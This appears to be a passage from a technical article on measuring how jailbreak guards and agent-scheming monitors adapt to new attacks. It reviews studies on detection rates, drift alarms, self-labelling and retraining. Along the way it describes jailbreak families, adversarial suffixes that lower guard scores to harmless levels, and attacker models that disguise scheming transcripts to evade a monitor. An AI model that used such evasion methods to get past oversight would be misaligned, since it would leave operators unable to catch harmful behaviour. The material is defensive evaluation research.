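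The researchers disguised 1,050 harmful requests with ten jailbreak techniques, using different requests for each technique. Each update used one new example, so k is the number of updates. They reset each guard to its original state before moving to the next technique.

The number of updates needed to reach the best rate varied widely, from 2 to 38 for the GPT-2 guard (median two) and from 4 to 44 for the larger Llama Guard (median four). Attacks that wrap a request in a fixed template took few updates to learn. On two such attacks, AIM and SmartGPT, the GPT-2 guard reached its best rate after two updates and Llama Guard after about four to six.

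All the guards learned to detect requests in Base64, a text encoding, and in Zulu more slowly than the other attacks, and they often levelled off at a lower detection rate. A template repeats the same words in every attack, so one example contains most of what a guard needs to recognise the next. Encoding or translation changes all the words, and two requests in the same code may share little visible text. In another test, the researchers updated a single GPT-2 guard on all ten techniques in turn, moving on once it did well enough on the current one. Its final detection rate was 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu, compared with 100% for each of the other eight.

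Counting updates until each guard reaches its own best rate also lets a single prompt change the score greatly. With 50 test prompts, each is worth two percentage points, so a guard that reaches 98% after two updates and 100% after 38 scores 38. A fixed target, such as 90%, would avoid this.

A more serious problem is that the updates contained only attacks, so a guard could reach a 100% detection rate by flagging more of everything. To check for damage, Yang and colleagues measured F1 on 640 harmful and 314 harmless prompts in ordinary language. The GPT-2 guard had a median F1 of 85% after the updates, and the larger Llama Guard had 80%.

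A guard that flags every prompt does surprisingly well on that test. If F1 treats harmful prompts as the ones to catch, as it usually does, such a guard scores

F1 = 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 80%

That is the same as Llama Guard's median and almost the same as the GPT-2 guard's score when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights instead of using LoRA. The fully fine-tuned guard's F1 was between 80.0% and 80.1% for all ten techniques, and it detected 100% of each. It may have been flagging nearly everything. F1 alone can't prove this, but ten different updates would otherwise be unlikely to produce such similar scores.

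The LoRA version's F1 of 85% is better than flagging everything would score, but it is consistent with very different error rates. On this set of prompts, a guard could score 85% by catching 74% of harmful prompts with no false positives, or by catching all of them while flagging 71% of the harmless ones. The GPT-2 guard's F1 changed by only 0.4 points in either direction during the updates, which suggests that they did little damage, but the false-positive rate can't be determined from F1 alone. Measuring that rate directly, with the threshold set again after each update, would resolve the uncertainty.

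The comparison may also have favoured the GPT-2 guard. Its original training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts as examples of unusual text, and if any of these used the ten tested techniques, the families weren't fully new to it. The researchers also kept only the 992 prompts that the GPT-2 guard's novelty detector had flagged as unusual, which left out attacks that would never have triggered an update. The study is reasonable evidence that some families take longer to learn than others, but weaker evidence that the small guard learns faster than the large ones.

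### Crossing monitors with update procedures

A crossed design tests whether adaptation depends on the monitor or only on the update procedure. It combines every monitor with every procedure, using the same examples and false-positive budget throughout. If only the procedure matters, fine-tuning that works well on one monitor should work well on any reasonable monitor, and an operator can choose a good procedure without worrying about which monitor to apply it to.

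Suppose two monitors, X and Y, start with equal detection rates on a new family. The evaluator refits only the last step of each monitor, then restores both and fine-tunes them in full. The invented results below show three possible outcomes.

| What affects adaptation | X, refitted | X, fine-tuned | Y, refitted | Y, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the procedure | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
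| The monitor and the procedure, separately | 50% | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| The combination | 50% | 85% | 70% | 75% |

In the top row, the sceptic is right, and the choice of monitor makes no difference. In the middle row, Y leads by 15 points whichever procedure the operator uses, so it makes sense to say Y adapts better. In the bottom row, Y is better after refitting and X is better after fine-tuning, so neither adapts better in general.

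Statisticians call the effect in the bottom row an interaction. With two monitors and two procedures, its size is the difference between the improvements:

(X fine-tuned − X refitted) − (Y fine-tuned − Y refitted)

This is zero in the top and middle rows and 35 − 5 = 30 points in the bottom row. If the interaction is large compared with the average difference between the monitors, the evaluator should report each pair separately instead of giving the monitors a single ranking.

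The two image networks described earlier show this kind of interaction. Compared with refitting, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy by 19.1 points for the supervised network and 12.3 points for BYOL. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 6.8 points, while the networks' accuracies averaged over both procedures differ by only 1.6 points.

Yang and colleagues tested four of the six combinations of guard and training method. They trained all three guards with LoRA, but fully fine-tuned only the GPT-2 guard. Without full fine-tuning results for the two Llama Guards, we can't tell whether Llama Guard's slower learning comes from the guard itself or from how well LoRA suits it.

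A learning rate that suits a model with 137 million parameters may be too high or too low for one with 8 billion, so using the same settings everywhere can make a comparison unfair. The evaluator should tune each combination separately, with the same number of attempts, on families not used in the final test. Otherwise, an apparent difference between monitors may only reflect which one had better settings.

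Some monitors can't use every procedure. A probe has no prompt to add examples to, and customers usually can't fine-tune a commercial guard they reach over the internet. The evaluator should mark these combinations as unavailable instead of counting them as failures. It's also useful to compare monitors using the best procedure available to each, since the operator will probably use that one. The evaluator has to choose that procedure on other families too, because choosing it from the final test results would exaggerate its performance.

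Detection rates near 100% can make an interaction appear where none exists. If refitting already brings Y to 96%, fine-tuning can add at most four points. Harder families or a stricter limit on false positives leave more room for improvement.

A fully crossed test of three monitors, three procedures, eight families, three values of k and ten draws requires 2,160 updates. An evaluator with less compute could start with two procedures that differ greatly, such as refitting the last step and full fine-tuning. If the monitors rank in the same order under both, a larger test may not be necessary.

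### Retraining an agent monitor on its misses

Transcript monitors need a somewhat different test, because the attacks are long records of an agent's work and few real examples exist. *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade* (Merkelbach and Hobbhahn, December 4, 2026) reports an experiment on retraining such a monitor. Merkelbach ran the experiment during a fellowship with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Scheming here means that an agent secretly works against the wishes of the people it serves. The monitor reads a transcript and scores it from 0 (harmless) to 10 (severe scheming).

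The researchers trained an attacker model to disguise scheming that the monitor had caught, then retrained the monitor on disguised cases it missed. To test the retrained monitor, they had six other language models disguise scheming transcripts that both it and the original monitor had flagged. The retrained monitor was substantially harder to deceive than the original. It also improved modestly at detecting scheming in general, even on kinds of data it hadn't seen in training, and it became harder to evade in new domains.

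Starting with transcripts that both monitors flag makes the comparison fair. Neither monitor has an advantage before the disguise, so any difference afterwards comes from how much the disguise affects each one. A monitor retrained against one attacker might learn only that attacker's habits, so it matters that the researchers used none of the six attackers to train it. They did build their trained attacker from one of the six, Qwen3-235B, so the other five are the stronger test.

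These results correspond to the variants column of an adaptation curve. They show that a monitor can learn from its misses to catch disguises by other attackers, which regular expressions largely failed to do in RapidResponseBench. They don't show how many misses the monitor needed. An evaluator could find out by retraining the monitor on 1, 5 and 25 missed transcripts and repeating the test each time.

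Harmless transcripts matter as much here as in tests of jailbreak guards, because a monitor that gave every transcript a higher score would also be harder to evade. The retrained monitor's modest gain in general detection suggests that it did more than raise every score, provided the gain remains when both monitors flag the same share of harmless transcripts.

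## Testing a monitor on attacks in the order they appeared

In the tests so far, someone has already found the new attack, labelled examples of it and passed them to the update procedure. An operator has to do that work too, and can't train the monitor on a new attack until somebody notices it among thousands of harmless requests. If finding five examples takes three months, a monitor that needs only five to recover is still little help.

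A dated-stream test includes the step of noticing a new attack. The evaluator replays old traffic in the order it arrived, and on each date gives the monitor and its operator only what they would have had by then. The result is an adaptation curve with time on the horizontal axis instead of the number of examples.

### Running the test

1. Collect attacks and harmless traffic that carry dates, and divide both into periods, such as weeks.
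2. Train the monitor and set its threshold using only the first period.
3. Score the next period. Record the detection and false-positive rates before the monitor learns anything from that period.
4. Run the update procedure on whatever the operator would have by then. If reviewers need two weeks to label a prompt, labels from week 10 can't enter the training data until week 12.
5. Set the threshold again on harmless traffic that has already arrived, then return to step 3.

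Researchers who study learning from data streams call this order "test, then train". Each example is used to test the monitor before it is added to the monitor's training data.

The evaluator should run three versions of the monitor on the same stream: one that stays frozen after the first period, one that learns from correct labels for every item, and one that uses the operator's real update procedure. Suppose the frozen version catches 90% of later attacks and the version with correct labels catches 98%. If the version with the operator's procedure catches 94%, it achieves half of the available gain.

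### Lessons from malware detection

Malware researchers met this problem years earlier. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for testing classifiers of malicious Android apps:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and harmless examples in a test period must come from the same dates.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must match the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

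The date-matching rule is easy to break by accident with prompts. If the attacks come from 2023 and the harmless requests from 2026, a monitor can score well by recognising a prompt's year.

The researchers applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. DREBIN, a linear classifier, had an F1 of 0.91 when they split the apps at random and 0.58 when they split them by date. MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android functions, dropped from 0.83 to 0.32. With the random split, almost every malware family in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

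Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time to summarise performance over time. An evaluator calculates it like the area under an adaptation curve, but with equally spaced periods instead of numbers of examples, so a classifier that is perfect throughout scores 1. They applied it to F1, but for a monitor the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is better, because F1 changes with the share of attacks in the data.

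DREBIN and a deep neural network that used the same features performed similarly on a random split of realistic data. Over the two later years, the network had an area of 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. Neither classifier received updates during that time, so the difference reflects how fast they went out of date. Measuring how well they adapt requires computing the same area for updated versions. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended edition of the work, reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

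The area under the curve of detection rate over time doesn't show whether a monitor had a bad month. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks in five months out of six, but only 50% in the third month, has an area of 86%, the same as one that catches 86% every month. If the bad month comes last, the area is 90.5%, because the first and last months count half as much as the others. A report should therefore include the detection rate for each period.

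### A detector that labels its own training data

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) tests a jailbreak detector on queries in the order they appeared. Its benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023.

The stream is partly simulated. The researchers drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day they sampled ten templates, favouring either the most popular ones or those gaining votes fastest, and later combined each with a different harmful request. The other 900 jailbreaks came from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless queries came from WildChat. If results for prompts with the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 sampled prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

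The detector was a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When it was trained on the first month of data and then frozen, its miss rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The next table shows average miss rates over the whole test period.

| Version | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
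| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The last row shows the results of training without new human labels after the first month. Each week the current detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on everything collected so far, treating those classifications as correct. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's attacks were similar enough to earlier ones that the detector labelled nearly all of them correctly, so the next detector had accurate labels to train on.

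Self-labelling was fragile, however. The table shows detection rates at 1% false positives for other versions in *JailbreaksOverTime*. The last column is the share of the gain from correct labels that self-labelling recovered.

| Detector and starting labels | Frozen | Correct labels | Own labels | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Llama, one week | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% | −28% |
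| TinyLlama, a smaller model, one month | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% | 18% |
| Llama with only a new last step trained, one month | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% | −23% |

With correct labels, all four versions reach between 99.7% and 99.9%. They would have looked equally adaptable in a test that supplied the labels, but only one could adapt without them. The negative figures shouldn't be taken too literally, since the researchers ran most of these experiments once and the frozen detector's rate in the main experiment had an uncertainty of two points either way. But the gap between 99.8% and roughly 95% to 97% is large enough to matter.

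To save effort, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the data where the detector's predictions were least certain. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as never retraining.

The benchmark's mix of traffic probably also inflates the method's results. About one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, nearly every prompt the detector labels as an attack is one. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, about half of those labels would be wrong, and the detector would still train on them.

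Wholly new attacks are the hardest to detect. Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelling detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods that are not in the benchmark. GCG adds strings of seemingly random characters to a request. The detector caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. If these attacks had arrived in the stream, it would have labelled about nine in ten of them harmless and trained on those wrong labels.

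For such attacks the researchers built a second detector, which they call active monitoring. It looks at what a prompt does to a model instead of how the prompt is worded:

1. A moderation filter checks the protected model's reply, and only prompts that produced a harmful reply go further.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, into the template and sends them to a small language model.
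4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the template a jailbreak.

This method caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. On the main benchmark, at 1% false positives, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreaks and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful reply. It needs no labels or training, but it can't recognise an attack that hasn't yet worked. It suits an operator who wants examples for an analyst to check before the next update.

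### Noticing a change in the scores

Operators can also watch the monitor's scores as a group. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) distinguishes this stream-level detection from ordinary prompt-level detection. A stream-level alarm means that recent prompts, taken together, no longer resemble earlier ones, so somebody should read a sample of them.

Suppose a change begins after prompt c and the alarm goes off at prompt a. If a is greater than c, the detection delay is a − c. Otherwise the alarm is false. An evaluator can express the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alarm during a fixed stretch of unchanged traffic, or as the average number of prompts before a false alarm, called the average run length. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the average run length alongside the delay.

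A detection delay can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at every prompt has almost no delay. With an average run length of 10,000 prompts between false alarms, a service that handles a million prompts a day would get about 100 false alarms daily. Repeated checks, such as reading every message in a transcript, add more false alarms.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured both detection and adaptation for four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, one fine-tuned from DeBERTa and the other from a moderation classifier called Text-Moderation. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful text inside long documents, public jailbreaks, or attacks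 with GCG suffixes.

The alarm used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares a window of recent scores with a window from the start of the stream:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_start(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores in a window that are at or below x. If 10% of the early scores exceed 0.5 and 40% of the recent ones do, D is at least 0.3. Leong set each alarm threshold using the highest values of D in 50 streams that contained no change.

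Across 800 runs, the system detected 86.8% of the shifts, with a mean delay of 39.7 prompts when it used windows of 100 scores. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change produced no alarm. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms rather than missed shifts. The delay varied with both the classifier and the attack. With DeBERTa it was 28 prompts for paraphrases and 37 for suffixes, while with Llama Guard it was 70 prompts for paraphrases and 28 for suffixes.

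False-alarm rates on the unchanged 500-prompt streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. Some of the same prompts were also used to set the thresholds, so the true rates may be higher.

The experiment measured whether the classifier's scores changed, not whether it became less accurate. After the change, nearly every prompt was harmful, so a classifier that caught them all would have set off the alarm just as a failing one would. Real attacks are also a small part of traffic. If a share q of recent prompts are attacks and the rest are unchanged, the underlying difference between the two distributions is at most q, so attacks that make up 1% of traffic can add no more than 0.01 to D. In one of Leong's set-ups, the alarm threshold was 0.292. In a simulation, attacks had to make up about 20% of traffic before the alarm went off in 80% of streams.

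CUSUM is more sensitive to weak, lasting changes because it keeps a running total of small excesses over the normal score until the total passes a limit. In the same simulation, it detected attacks that made up 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. But on more varied harmless traffic, one run of CUSUM gave false alarms in every stream, while another gave hardly more than on the original traffic, and Leong could not reconcile the two. Varied traffic also raised the false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method from 4.3% to 23.4%, though setting new thresholds on that traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

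The attacks an operator most needs to notice may not change the scores at all. Leong collected 22 attacks whose suffixes had lowered DeBERTa's scores to those of harmless text, and monitoring DeBERTa's scores produced no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa with a second classifier, Llama Guard, helped. Their disagreement was unusually large on 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe, compared with 6 of 49 when the suffixes were random.

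### Recalibration that failed without an error

Leong also tested automatic recalibration after an alarm. The method adapts the conformal threshold rule to changed traffic by giving more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Resemblance is estimated by a logistic regression trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones using their embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier computes to represent a text.

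For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old texts from new ones perfectly, because each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers and there were only a few hundred texts. Every old text then looked equally unlike the new traffic and received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. The system gave no error message, and a common check, the effective sample size, looked reassuring at 300 out of 300 because it is highest when all the weights are equal.

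Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed this for two of the three. The target was that, in 90% of cases, the labels the system considered possible would include the true one. On the public jailbreaks, compression raised that share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Both failed again at 128 numbers.

Leong did not check whether this improvement held for the other shifts. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, and this kind of reweighting isn't designed to correct for that change. An operator who automates recalibration should measure the error rates afterwards on a few newly labelled prompts.

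### Watching for something more useful than changed scores

A fixed statistic can only find the kind of change it measures. Zhou and colleagues let the alarm system learn what to look for as data arrive. At each step it proposes some property that seems to have become more common, such as a topic, and in effect bets that the next observation will have it. The return, r, is the property's value for that observation minus its average over a calibration set from before the change. The system's wealth grows according to

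Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

where λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, the returns average about zero and wealth grows by only about one unit per observation, so an alarm set at 1,000 has an average run length of roughly 1,000 or more. If the system has found a real change and each bet returns a steady 10%, wealth passes 1,000 after 48 observations. The guarantee holds exactly only as the calibration set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

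The researchers tested this on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and clinical notes drafted by AI. In one version, a language model proposed the properties as yes-or-no questions. When reviews that mentioned a restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52% to 88% of the stream, this version learned to ask about atmosphere and detected the change with the shortest delay of the practical methods at the same false-alarm level. A question like that could also help an operator choose which prompts to read. But none of the tests involved attackers, and the changes were much larger than a rare jailbreak would cause.

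Even a real change may be harmless. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) compared jumps in how unfamiliar the prompts looked with how often a system then exceeded its error limit. On all three real datasets, larger jumps were followed by fewer violations.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined several alarms for a classifier of toxic comments. From older to newer comments on news sites, the measure of overall change in the text was 0.0775, below its alarm threshold of 0.30. Two other alarms went off because the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points and the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed had risen by 1.23 points.

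Both of those alarms used information that a live operator would lack, namely human annotations and the correct labels. The measures that needed only the classifier's output, such as its average score and uncertainty, barely changed. The experiment is good evidence that measuring overall text drift can miss a harmful change, but it also suggests that operators can't notice some changes without labelling at least a sample of their traffic.

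After an alarm, DriftGuard also selects 800 recent examples to train on, mostly toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, along with harmless ones it is likely to flag and some borderline cases. On the newer comments, detection rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, and the published accuracy implies that the false-positive rate stayed at about 21%. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, detection rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but by the same calculation the false-positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so part of the improvement came from flagging more text overall, hateful or not.

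Xin and colleagues report higher detection with DriftGuard than with a random choice of 800 examples, but their figures for the random choice are inconsistent with those for DriftGuard. For the news comments, the random-choice figures imply that a third of the test set was toxic, while the DriftGuard figures imply that half was.

A small number of human labels can be more useful if a language model labels the remaining prompts. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's error rate this way and correct for the language model's labelling mistakes. Suppose the language model's labels give an error rate of 3% on 10,000 prompts. On 200 prompts that people have also labelled, its labels give 2% and theirs give 4%. The corrected estimate is 3% + (4% − 2%) = 5%. The method raises an alarm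 only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a chosen amount, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The method tracks the average error since deployment, so it reacts slowly once a monitor has been deployed for a long time. After 50 weeks with no extra error, a week with ten extra percentage points of error raises the average by only 0.2 points. An operator could restart the average at regular intervals, but this would somewhat reduce the method's statistical power.

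In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) detected a change and then repaired the monitor in a single experiment. They trained probes on the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 to estimate the chance that each of its verdicts was wrong, and set an alarm for a lasting rise in those estimates. They then added harmful content from ten categories the probes had not seen, one category at a time and in growing amounts. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, by which point the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

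After each alarm, the system obtained labels for recent examples and refitted the probes, which can reverse Llama Guard's verdicts. In 79 of 100 cases, refitting on a limited number of labels restored the earlier performance to within set tolerances. The remaining cases needed fine-tuning. This is close to the full sequence an operator goes through, but a language model supplied the labels, and the new content covered an unfamiliar subject and was not disguised to fool the monitor.

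Operators who combine an alarm with automatic retraining should check whether the retraining can keep the alarm from going off. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes classifiers that adapt so quickly that their errors never build up enough to trigger it. That is fine if the adaptation worked, but a self-labelling monitor may have adapted in the wrong direction. Also tracking the scores of a frozen copy of the monitor would avoid the problem.

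### Limits of dated attacks

Few collections of attacks include dates, and the attacks in JailbreaksOverTime end in December 2023. Most of them are role-play templates for chatbots, and the benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations, so its results are weak evidence about attacks on today's agents. Leong inserted public jailbreaks at a fixed point in the stream, regardless of when people wrote them, so the study's "temporal" shift doesn't test a monitor on attacks in the order they appeared.

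*BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 30,552 distinct prompt injections observed in real use between September 2025 and September 2026. Each has a date, so an evaluator can pick a cutoff and test a detector only on injections that appeared later.

Even good dates may be too late to measure noticing. For the JailbreakChat templates, Piet and colleagues dated each jailbreak from the day its votes peaked and ignored its earlier use. That removes the first days or weeks of an attack, when it is rare and hardest to spot. Any collection also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, so it will tend to make noticing look easier than it is.

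The attackers in a recorded stream also can't respond to the monitor. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. In real use, an update that blocks one jailbreak gives people a reason to look for another. Self-labelling worked because attacks changed slowly, and they could start to change faster. When Leong gave an attacker full access to two related classifiers, the attacker got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

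To include attackers' responses to the monitor, an evaluator can replace part of the recorded traffic with new attacks from people or models targeting the monitor's current version. After each update, these attackers get a fixed amount of time and a fixed number of attempts, and the evaluator adds their successful attacks to the next period's traffic. Two monitors tested this way will face different attacks, so the evaluator needs several attackers and repeated runs to tell whether a difference in results comes from the monitors or from the attackers' luck.

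## Counting what an update costs and what it breaks

An update can raise detection of a new attack and still leave the operator worse off, because it weakens the monitor elsewhere or arrives too late to matter. Besides the gain on the new attack, the evaluator should record six things for every update:

- the detection rate on each old attack family
- the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic
- the false-positive rate on borderline harmless requests, such as a student's question about ransomware
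- the number of examples that people labelled
- the number of hours that people worked
- the exposure window, which is the time from the first use of the attack to the deployment of an update that catches it

Resetting the threshold on ordinary traffic after an update can keep the false-positive rate on that traffic within its limit, but the monitor may still flag many more borderline requests than it did before.

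### Retention in each attack family

Retention is the change in the detection rate on an old family f:

R(f) = D₁(f) − D₀(f)

Retention is D₁ − D₀, where D₀ is the detection rate on the old attacks before the update and D₁ is the rate afterwards, both at the same false-positive budget. A retention of zero means the monitor detects the old attacks at the same rate as before. In the two-feature example, refitting to the ciphered attacks alone gave a retention of −81 points.

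An average over families can hide a serious loss. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the attacks in each of twelve families, and an update lowers one of them to 30%. Average retention is only −5 points, but an attacker who discovers the weak family can use it every time. The evaluator should report retention for every family and highlight the largest loss.

When an update is tested on many attack families, the largest measured loss is partly due to chance. Suppose an update changes the monitor's verdict on 6% of the attacks in every family, equally often in each direction, so that no family's true detection rate changes. With 100 test attacks per family, the worst of twelve families would still show a loss of about four points on average. Testing that family again on fresh attacks would show whether the loss is real.

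The evaluator also has to retest the earlier attack families after later updates. Yang and colleagues conclude that their guard still detects earlier attacks after ten consecutive updates, but they describe testing it after each update on the attack it had just learned, which doesn't measure retention.

### How Sangfor updates its guardrail

The security company Sangfor has used a system called SESG to update its production guardrail since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, published in August 2026, describes the system and reports several of the costs listed above. Two of the paper's eight authors work at Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so these are largely a vendor's figures about its own product.

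The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. Each update goes through five steps:

1. Staff confirm that the guardrail has failed on a new threat. They write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
2. Language models generate about 4,000 labelled examples in about five hours. For a new jailbreak technique, they work out rewriting rules and apply them to existing requests. For a new kind of harmful content, they write harmful examples and harmless ones on the same topic.
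3. The system checks the labels and rebalances the examples, which takes about three hours.
4. It trains a new guardrail in about six hours, using eight H100 graphics processors.
5. It tests the result. A version is ready for release if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has dropped by five points or less. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new examples. In other cases it adds a round of reinforcement learning, which takes about eight hours. After two failures, staff take over.

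The release rule uses the largest drop in score on any earlier threat instead of the average drop. But it compares each version only with the one before, so the score on one threat could fall four points in each of five updates and every update would still pass. Also comparing each threat's score with its best earlier score would prevent this.

### Rebalancing the training examples

When a threat is unfamiliar, the guardrail tends to make mostly one kind of error, either missing requests it should flag or flagging harmless ones. The first version missed most requests for help with gambling, but it flagged two thirds of harmless role-play prompts. Training only on the examples it gets wrong could therefore push it too far in the opposite direction.

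SESG runs the current guardrail eight times on each new example. It keeps every hard example, which is one the guardrail gets wrong or is uncertain about in any run. It also keeps some easy examples, with a higher share from the class the guardrail already handles well. The researchers compared this rule with three alternatives, including one that kept a higher share from the other class.

| Training examples | Gambling: attacks caught | Gambling: harmless flagged | Role-play: attacks caught | Role-play: harmless flagged |
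|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Rebalanced | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Rebalanced in reverse | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |

Reversing the rule lowered detection by about two points on each threat. It also raised the false-positive rate on gambling from 1.5% to 8.0%, but hardly changed it on role-play. The direction of the rebalancing seems to matter, though two threats are little evidence for a general conclusion.

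Leaving out the easy examples lowered F1 more. The paper reports a loss of eight to nine points on both threats, but the error rates for role-play imply an F1 of about 93.6, not the published 89.4, which would make the role-play loss about five points.

Rebalancing did little better than training on all 4,000 examples. Its main benefit is a smaller training set, with 2,740 examples for gambling and 2,235 for role-play. SESG trains every version from the base model on the examples kept from all earlier rounds, so rebalancing reduces the amount of training in each update.

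### Results on new and old threats

The researchers followed six of the threats Sangfor dealt with between April and June 2026. Three were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, using role-play, and disguising requests as mathematics. The other three were false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The table shows F1 scores on test sets drawn mainly from Sangfor's production traffic. The last column is for AdaptiveGuard, the adaptive system by Yang and colleagues.

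| Threat | First version | After its own update | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

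No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points between its own update and the final update, probably because each update trained on all the old examples as well. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing.

The updates also preserved general screening performance. Average F1 on six public benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8 over the six updates, and no benchmark ended more than 0.3 points below its starting score. Separate scores matter because an average can hide a loss on one benchmark. The fourth update lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark by four points, even though the average over all six benchmarks rose by 0.2. The next update reversed most of that loss.

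These are F1 scores, so they don't measure retention as defined above. The paper also doesn't report a false-positive rate on ordinary production traffic, which an operator would need before copying the method.

Three further test sets contain only attacks, which the researchers reproduced from published methods. Without harmless examples, F1 depends only on the detection rate D, and

D = F1 / (2 − F1)

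with F1 written as a fraction. The final scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 therefore correspond to detection rates of 89%, 94% and 86%, up from 60%, 70% and 56% for the first version. The updates did carry over to attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic, but up to one in seven still got through.

The researchers ran the same six updates on three other base models. Two of these started within about a point of Sangfor's model on general screening, but they scored lower on dangerous advice (about 36, compared with 61) and higher on classical Chinese (about 90, compared with 73). After the updates, all four models scored at least 95.6 on every threat. With thousands of generated examples per threat, the choice of base model made little difference to the final scores.

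### Two threats that triggered no update

AdaptiveGuard never updated in response to the territorial claims or the dangerous advice. It starts an update only when a prompt looks unlike its training data, and these prompts looked ordinary because only their content, not their wording, was false or dangerous. One asks whether the hot pot in Chongqing has switched to Korean chilli paste, on the false premise that the city belongs to South Korea. Another advises people to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas.

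SESG avoided this problem mainly because people noticed the threats. Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, and customers report most of the new kinds of harmful content. The system also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and staff decide whether each group represents a new threat.

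AdaptiveGuard's low scores on those two threats therefore reflect its trigger's performance and don't show that its update procedure would have failed with labelled examples. On the other four threats, the trigger flagged only 20% to 60% of the generated examples, but the researchers gave AdaptiveGuard all of them anyway. It still scored lower than SESG on each of these threats, which is better evidence of a difference between the update procedures.

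The comparison is also biased towards SESG because Sangfor decided what counted as a false territorial claim and trained its guardrail on that policy. A guardrail from another company may miss such claims because its developer never meant it to flag them.

### What the reported hours include

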